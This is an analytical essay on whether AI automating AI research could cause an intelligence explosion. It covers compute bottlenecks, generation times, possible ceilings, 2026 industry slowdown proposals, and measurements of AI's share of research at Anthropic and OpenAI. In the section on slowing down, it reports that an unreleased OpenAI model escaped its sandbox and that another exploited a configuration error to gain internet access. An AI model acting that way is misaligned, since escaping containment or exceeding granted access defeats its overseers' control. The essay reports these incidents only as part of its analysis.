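If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, a thousand times as much labour only doubles research input, and a million times as much would add almost nothing further. If the elasticity is 2, a thousand times as much labour multiplies research input by 266.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put F in place of L in the growth model and worked out when software progress would explode on fixed chips:

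- If σ is above 1, the condition is m > b, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is m(1 − *w*) > b, where *w* is the weight of computing power in research.
- If σ is below 1, b would have to be negative, so that ideas got easier to find as software improved. A fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even in the middle case, where Ho and Whitfill give computing a weight of about two-thirds, effective returns fall to a third of their original value. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for image recognition from 1.26 to 0.42. All their estimates end up below 1.

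But an elasticity below 1 can still allow a very large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2, or an elasticity of about 0.83. Even unlimited superintelligent labour would then speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold, but that would let a company make a decade of progress at today's pace in four months. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find, again without reaching a plateau.

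### What four companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing power can easily replace people, the companies should have used far more of it per employee.

Computing per employee rose with pay relative to the price of computing, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). This means a 10% rise in relative pay goes with about 28% more computing per employee. If this estimate is right, an explosion would depend only on whether m exceeds b.

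The first estimate treats experiments of any size as equally useful. But researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow, since an idea that improves a tiny model may do nothing for a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive. The resulting elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

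The data are too weak for us to choose between the two. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates based on job advertisements and similar sources.

The worst gap in the data is research computing, which companies rarely disclose. The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data, which makes it hard to learn how companies trade experiments against people. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

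The first estimate has its own problems. If it described research correctly, allowing for the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed it, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. It also falls to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently. The paper describes that result as qualitatively similar, but by the paper's own condition, a value below 1 rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find.

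### How small can a useful experiment be?

Better software may also ease the limit on experiments because, as Forethought points out, efficiency gains reduce the compute each one needs. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments that involve training such a model.

In the growth model, this could remove the problem altogether. Suppose each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, research input doubles whatever the elasticity between them, and progress accelerates whenever m exceeds b.

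The argument fails if experiments have to match the leading model's level as it improves. A training method that is twice as efficient doubles what the company gets from each experiment, but it also doubles what the company gets from the leading model's training run. Whitfill and Wu note that the two effects cancel, so the company can run no more experiments at the leading model's level than before.

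Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict results in large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought takes this to suggest that AI researchers might skip many large experiments. They might also catch mistakes before running anything, stop failing experiments early, and turn to improvements that need little computing power, such as better ways of prompting a finished model.

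But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than learning whether a new design still helps at that size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research suggesting that the improvements that help large models most also need the most computing to find and test. Tadepalli's evidence from retrained designs also suggests this, since most of the gain came from changes whose value depends on size.

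It is also not enough for AI researchers to be good at working from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if each experiment needs only a thousandth of the leading model's computing, a company can run a thousand times as many, but that number stays fixed and eventually limits progress. To escape the limit, the researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments as they improved.

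This seems to me the strongest objection to an explosion from software alone, and it is also one that researchers can test.

### Experiments that could help settle it

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from existing data, and they propose experiments instead. A company or institute could randomly assign different computing budgets to research teams and count the useful improvements each team finds. In the formula with equal weights, a team with a tenth of the usual computing would have 43% of the usual research input if the elasticity were 2, 18% if it were 0.5, and 10% if it were 0. With enough teams, differences of that size should be visible. Whitfill and Wu also hope to run randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

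Another test would take algorithms that work in small training runs and try them in progressively larger ones. If most kept their advantage, scarce computing would be less of an obstacle. A third would vary the training data and the algorithms separately to measure how much of past "software" progress came from better data. Ho and Whitfill say an explosion would look less likely if most of that progress came from data.

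Such experiments have two limits. Testing whether an invention works at the scale of the leading training runs requires a run that large, which few organisations outside the biggest AI companies can afford. A trial with human teams would also measure how well humans cope with scarce chips, and AI researchers might cope better.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the experiments would reveal much that ordinary machine learning research hadn't already covered. The commenter would rather study the tasks that AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing them, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty in learning on the job. That would show how close AI is to supplying the labour in the model, but not what the labour could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, which the randomised budgets would test.

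## How fast could improvement run, and where would it level off?

In the standard growth model, software improves continuously, and each improvement immediately helps produce the next. That is why infinitely many doublings can fit into less than four years when the returns to research are high enough. Real AI research moves in steps, because a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help develop its successor. Toby Ord calls the length of each step the "generation time" and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

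Ord compares the process to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps, one every tenth of a second. Steps that short hardly matter, so a continuous model describes the noise well, but steps in AI research can last months or years.

### Why the rounds would have to keep shrinking

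Suppose each round doubles AI's ability. The first round takes a year, the next takes half a year, the next a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two years, because

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

If the first round of improvement took a year, each later round took half as long as the one before, and the gains per round didn't shrink, infinitely many rounds would finish within two years and ability would pass every finite level. But the twentieth round would have to take about one minute, and the fortieth less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

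If no round can take less than a month, the first four rounds still take 22.5 months in total, and every later round takes a month. AI completes 5 rounds in two years, 17 in three years and 41 in five. After three years it is about 131,000 times as capable as at the start.

A finite number of rounds gives a finite total, however large the gain from each round. If ability started at 2 and each round squared it, five rounds would bring it to about 4 billion.

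If each round takes half as long as the one before, by contrast, even a small fixed gain per round would be enough to send ability to infinity in finite time, because there would be infinitely many rounds. Ord proves that this can happen only if both the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

The generation time can shrink towards zero without AI ever getting through infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and AI would get through about 12,000 rounds in the first ten years.

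Ord has a good argument against AI's ability becoming infinite in a finite time, though he doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. AI could still pass genius level quickly. If each round of improvement took a month and doubled AI's ability, AI would become about 4,000 times as capable every year. If getting from genius level to far beyond it took ten doublings, AI would do it in ten months. Ord also points out that running today's progress ten times faster would bring a decade of it each year.

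Forecasters who track only how long ability takes to double can miss whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter or producing larger gains. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks to about three weeks, which might look as if ability is heading towards infinity, but the company still completes only four rounds a year. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long each round takes, especially the training.

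How quickly an AI could complete a round of improvement depends on what it is improving. Ord estimates that it could take decades to develop a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips, and months to find a better way of training a model. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives a finished model its tools and instructions, might take seconds. But an AI that redesigned only its scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes, so the fastest rounds can't sustain an intelligence explosion by themselves.

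### From human pace to machine pace

Ord thinks there is probably a shortest possible generation time. If so, he expects an explosion to go through several phases.

At first humans do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth accelerates. If each round doubles ability, cutting its length from a year to three months raises growth from twofold to sixteenfold a year. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace. Finally, as AI approaches some limit on ability, growth slows and the curve flattens into an S shape.

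In this account, progress stops accelerating once companies can't make training runs any shorter, well before AI's ability stops rising. A forecaster might mistake the end of acceleration for a sign that AI was close to its ceiling.

The machine-paced phase is the least certain part of the forecast. Growth in this phase is exponential only if every round improves AI by the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible. If every round added the same amount, progress would be linear. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, each round would add less than the last, and the curve might flatten earlier and more gradually than in Ord's diagram.

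### Where could the ceiling be?

Ord lists six kinds of limit that could stop AI systems from improving. He doesn't estimate how high these limits are, but there are reasons to expect some to be much closer to genius level than others.

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best human was already close to this limit in draughts, but in most sciences it is probably far above genius level.
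- Resources are limited too. Until an AI spread to other stars, it would have only one star's energy. But the Sun gives off enough power for about 10²⁵ human brains at 20 watts each, so this limit is nowhere near genius level.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. This is unlikely to hold AI near genius level, because a company that can run a million geniuses can give one AI a million times as much computing power as a genius needs. If that didn't make the AI any smarter, the problem would be its algorithms.
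- The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other kind of program on the same chips. This limit could be near genius level, and nobody knows how to calculate it. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that it is higher than that in at least one field.
- Training data may lack information that an AI needs, especially about context and about skills that people can't put into words. A surgeon may know how healthy tissue feels without being able to write it down. This limit could easily be near or even below genius level in some fields, quite apart from whether AI can surpass the people whose writing it learns from. New experiments could raise it, but only as fast as they produced results.
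- The first AI in the loop may have weaknesses that stop it from improving itself further. It might be poor at choosing research directions, for example, and build successors with the same fault. Because the loop would start with AI roughly as good as the best human researchers, a failure of this kind could easily leave AI near genius level.

The last three limits are the serious candidates for a plateau near genius level, and people might be able to overcome all of them. Someone could invent a different kind of algorithm, collect better data or start again with a different system. The plateau could last from a few months to many decades, depending on how hard the solution was to find.

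Ord also points out that intelligence explosions may end at different levels. If one company's AI inherited a serious weakness and another's didn't, the first might stop near genius level while the second went far beyond it.

### The same early data

It would be useful to know from today's progress which ceiling AI is heading for. A simple version of Ord's S-curve shows why this is difficult:

dA/dt = *k*A(1 − A/K)

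A is ability and K is the ceiling. When A is much smaller than K, the part in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, growth falls toward zero.

Suppose ability starts at 1, genius level is 100, and ability at first doubles about once a year. The table compares a ceiling at genius level with a ceiling 10,000 times higher.

| Years | Ability if the ceiling is 100 | Ability if the ceiling is 1,000,000 |
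|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 100 | 512,000 |

If each measurement could be off by 10%, nobody could tell the two apart in the first three years, but by the sixth year they clearly differ. In this formula, growth has slowed by a tenth when AI is a tenth of the way to the ceiling, so steady growth is good evidence that no ceiling is very close. But steady growth can't distinguish a ceiling a thousand times higher from one a million times higher.

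Real data may give less warning of a ceiling than this formula does. AI could improve at full speed until it needs a skill it lacks. Shorter rounds could also hide the slowdown. If each round brought half as much progress as before but took a quarter of the time, AI would be improving twice as fast.

Measuring returns to research has a similar problem. Ord notes that strong returns over one range of ability can't confirm that an explosion will continue, and weak returns can't rule one out, because returns may change later. He treats such measurements as limited evidence. He would also look at whether returns are rising or falling and how much shorter the rounds could get.

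### Has the AI levelled off, or only its score?

Whether AI seems to explode or level off can also depend on how researchers measure it. Ord's example is an AI that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. For an AI that does one-hour tasks, the same results look like this:

| Mean time between failures | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|
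| 10 hours | 90% |
| 100 hours | 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| Never fails | 100% |

The time between failures rises tenfold at each step and then becomes infinite. The percentage correct rises by 9 points, then by less than 1, and stops at 100. The same AI would therefore seem to improve explosively on a graph of the first measure and to level off on a graph of the second.

Neither graph would show whether this AI had passed genius level. An AI that never made a mistake in routine bookkeeping would have an infinite time between failures but might still be unable to do original science. Ord makes this point about METR's time horizons, which behave somewhat like the time between failures. An AI with an infinite horizon could do any task of the kind METR tests, however long, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

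Ratings in chess and Go cause a different problem, because the same progress can be correctly described as either steady or exponential. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds grow exponentially.

But a rating based on the logarithm of a program's odds of winning still grows without limit if the odds do. A percentage score can hide such growth because it can't exceed 100. To find out whether AI levels off near the best humans, researchers need a measure that can register performance well above theirs, such as games against ever stronger opponents or problems that nobody has solved.

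Computing efficiency can still improve, but it may be the wrong thing to measure. Ord calls the explosion in the standard growth model a "labour explosion" and considers it a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making each copy smarter. But he warns that even unlimited computing power might not make AI better than humans at everything, particularly where its answers can't be scored reliably.

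### How big might a software explosion be?

Davidson and Houlden estimated in 2025 how far and how fast software improvements alone could take AI. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress here is what better software and more chips together have produced per year recently. New chips would add to the progress from software.

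The scenario begins when AI can do all of the research that goes into better AI. Davidson and Houlden then simulated many possible explosions, using a range of values for three uncertain quantities:

- how much software progress speeds up when this AI first goes to work, which they put at 2 to 32 times
- the returns to research effort, *r*, which they put at 0.4 to 3.6
- how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits, which they put at between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold (6 to 16 factors of ten)

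If effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain and ten years is a ten-billionfold gain. A limit at a millionfold would allow only six years of progress, however fast the research went. Ten years of progress in a single year is less likely than three partly because some of the simulations reach their limit before making ten years of progress.

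Three years of progress would probably take AI well past the best human AI researchers, because the scenario starts with AI that can already do their job. It might not take AI past the best biologists. As in the other models, some of the gain could go into running more copies.

The estimate of the limits is the weakest part. Davidson based it on interviews about how much more efficient software might become than the human brain, then asked others to review the results. He agreed on LessWrong that the real uncertainty is "way bigger" than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also include limits below a millionfold, which would make an early plateau more likely.

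The time needed to train each generation makes the higher estimates harder to reach. Suppose three-month training runs limited a company to four generations a year. To make three years of normal progress in that year, each generation would have to bring nine months of progress. To make ten years of progress, each would have to bring two and a half years, which seems much harder.

### Slowing down on purpose

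AI could also stay near genius level because people decide not to build anything smarter. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the risk that automated research would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

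The letter called for the option to slow down later. It didn't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The letter said no company or country could easily slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but each fears losing it if the others keep going.

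OpenAI nonetheless paused some of its work without waiting for an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune).

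Anthropic's delay was longer and didn't follow an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next leading model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wanted better safeguards first and would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for part of the lost time.

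These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop training for days or weeks, but they aren't evidence of a technical limit. At a technical limit, companies would keep training new models that were no better than the old ones, whereas after a pause progress can resume as soon as training does. If ability stopped rising for a year, a forecaster would need to know whether companies had been trying to raise it.

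A pause may shorten the next round of improvement if researchers keep working on smaller experiments while they wait. The pause would then mostly delay improvement without changing where it levels off. A long enough delay could still give people time to improve safety research or agree on permanent limits.

Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to slow down, also proposed a rule that would lengthen the generation time. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. If training takes three months, a 90-day wait would cut the maximum number of rounds a company could complete in a year from four to about two.

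The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, adds that the rule would apply only to significantly more capable models and that safety work would get limited exceptions. Amodei compared one of his proposed waiting periods to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. In Ord's terms, the rule would set a minimum generation time but wouldn't limit ability, so each new model could still be far better than the last.

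On the same day, OpenAI proposed something closer to a ceiling. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise over time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

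OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is typically as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Perplexity therefore has a built-in limit, like the percentage of tasks done correctly. No point on the scale obviously corresponds to the best human scientists, so setting a threshold near genius level would require other tests to identify that level. Pachocki also acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

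Governments have not made any of this compulsory. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but by early December there was still no new law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that Amodei's rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply more easily than start-ups. A company that pauses on its own has to decide how long to hold off while its rivals keep training.

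## What do measurements of AI-driven AI research show?

Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know how much AI is already speeding up its own development. Outsiders could mostly only guess until 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and reported its findings in November. The companies' figures mostly measure how much work AI does, but the feedback loop depends on how much sooner that work produces the next model.

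### How much of the work does AI do?

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, according to the company's own count, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This percentage doesn't measure the code's importance, since ten lines that fix a failing training run can matter more than ten thousand lines of routine tests.

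In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involved.

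Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at level 3 or above in more than 90% of that work, and at level 5 in none of it. Even when Claude leads, a person still chooses the task and checks the work.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, Anthropic's researchers sampled 20% of the company's activities each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied on its own models for the ratings, so Claude was judging how much of the work Claude had done. A model might overstate Claude's share, or the messages might show that a task was finished but omit the corrections a person made along the way. Outside experts could check the ratings by rating some of the same tasks themselves.

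The jump from 1% to 26% may also make Claude's improvement look more sudden than it was. Suppose a typical task needed three human corrections in February and one in August. If the rater treats three corrections as close direction (level 3) and one as supervision (level 4), thousands of tasks move up a level at about the same time, though the model has improved only moderately.

OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people.

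eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding an improvement.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at tasks whose results it could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once, and that figure excludes the tasks that failed. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. This is real progress, but an agent that needs help at an unpredictable moment can't be left alone for long.

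### Why the pace can lag behind

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI now writes nearly all her code eight times as fast, her work as a whole goes about 1.5 times as fast:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.5.

Even if coding took no time, the figure would reach only about 1.7. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the researcher's other work as the limit instead of the time cells take to grow. The Next Web reports the same problem at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that the people who review it have become the constraint.

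Because AI labour is cheap, people also use it for tasks that weren't worth doing before. If a team used to complete ten tasks a week and its agents now complete another thirty of little value, AI does 75% of the team's tasks but the research goes hardly any faster. OpenAI gives a similar warning that the pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures on agent use. Its researchers are each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also have many more chips.

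Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the code figures nonetheless imply a large gain. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and each result takes fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding took no time, she could produce twice as many results, and so only twice as much code. An eightfold rise exceeds that limit, so researchers must be using the extra code in place of other work, or writing a lot of code that adds little.

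Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and finds that coding agents alone then make researchers at least twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. One reply to Kwa's post suggests that easier coding may let people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. I think Kwa's assumption is too strong, because AI has made code so easy to produce that people have less reason to write it sparingly.

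### Has progress sped up?

A better test is whether the models are improving faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The top score has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no obvious jump in 2026, when the companies started using agents heavily.

But the public record leaves out the newest models. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later,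 was only one point above it.

METR could also see scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. With those models included, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. An earlier estimate of 1.7 times, in the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5, was lower because it left out the newest models.

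Something other than AI could have caused the faster pace, such as the company buying more chips, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think these can explain why it has lasted so long. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considers that number very uncertain.

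Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by arguing that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a sensible reason to keep the details secret, but nobody outside can check the 80%, the most important number in the report, so readers have to take it largely on trust.

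The measure also has weaknesses. Its tests cover tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR thinks the tests may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

Staff opinion is much weaker evidence than test scores. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, citing its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. If the whole company were doing research 12 times as fast, a doubling in the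 pace of progress would be surprisingly small.

In the same review, METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the work itself. That seems to be happening at Anthropic. Its researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, and people still control the work. The feedback loop has therefore started before AI has matched the best human researchers, so AI could reach genius level sooner than expected from the earlier pace of progress.

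The observed speed-up was larger than some forecasters had expected. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. Zvi puts the speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, even though its forecasters had since lowered their estimates of AI's early usefulness.

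Under its safety rules, Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it hadn't reached that point. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had probably reached that point already. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, so whether Anthropic has reached that point depends on how one reads the rule and on numbers that nobody knows precisely.

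Amodei's claim in January that AI self-improvement had begun now has some independent support, at least for one company and for well-defined tasks. Anthropic repeated the claim more strongly in September, writing that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves" (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Amodei also predicted that self-improvement would "accelerate rapidly", which is harder to confirm because one year of scores is too little to show whether the pace will keep rising, as an intelligence explosion requires, or settle at the new rate.

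### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close AI is to that point. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would go on improving faster and faster even when the company stopped adding people and chips. Whether it does depends on three numbers multiplied together:

- the return to research, which is *r* in the growth model
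- how much research effort rises when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while staff and experimental computing have also roughly tripled. In Epoch's data, tenfold more computing power goes with about 15 more points on the capabilities index. The researchers assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect, so a 1% gain adds about 0.065 of a point.

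For the loop to sustain itself, that 0.065 of a point has to increase research effort by at least another 1%, so a full point has to increase it by about 15% (1/0.065 ≈ 15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. (One well-known trial that year found that it slowed experienced programmers down.) In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point was worth

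4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

That is below the 15% threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but they think each point now helps researchers more than it used to. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

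The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates of that rate. The table changes only that rate and keeps their other figures.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
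| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% per point would already be enough. But if engineers have become only twice as productive, each point has been worth about 4%, which is too little in every row. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that computing as effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

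A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. The central figures for the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. If new staff and chips would improve algorithms by 10% on their own, the resulting better AI would add another 5.6%, which would lead to a further 3.2% and so on, for a total of about 23%. So the loop could eventually more than double the pace of progress. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast is consistent with such a loop, in which progress would gradually slow again if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips.

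If they were reliable, the employees' latest answers would imply a stronger feedback loop. The 12-fold gain they reported in October was about twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per point, a doubling takes five points, so the newer model would have passed the threshold if it scored less than five points higher than Mythos 5, but not if it scored much more than five points higher.

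The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would cause growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper every year. The total cost falls from $100 million to $55 million in the first year and to $50.5 million in the second. After that, there is almost nothing left to save until AI can improve the other process too.

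AI research can accelerate on narrow abilities alone, such as optimising code, without the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. METR's figures can't rule this out, because they come from the kinds of task that are easiest to check.

The calculation leaves out a feedback loop that is already visible, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration may come from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, making up a larger share of the total.

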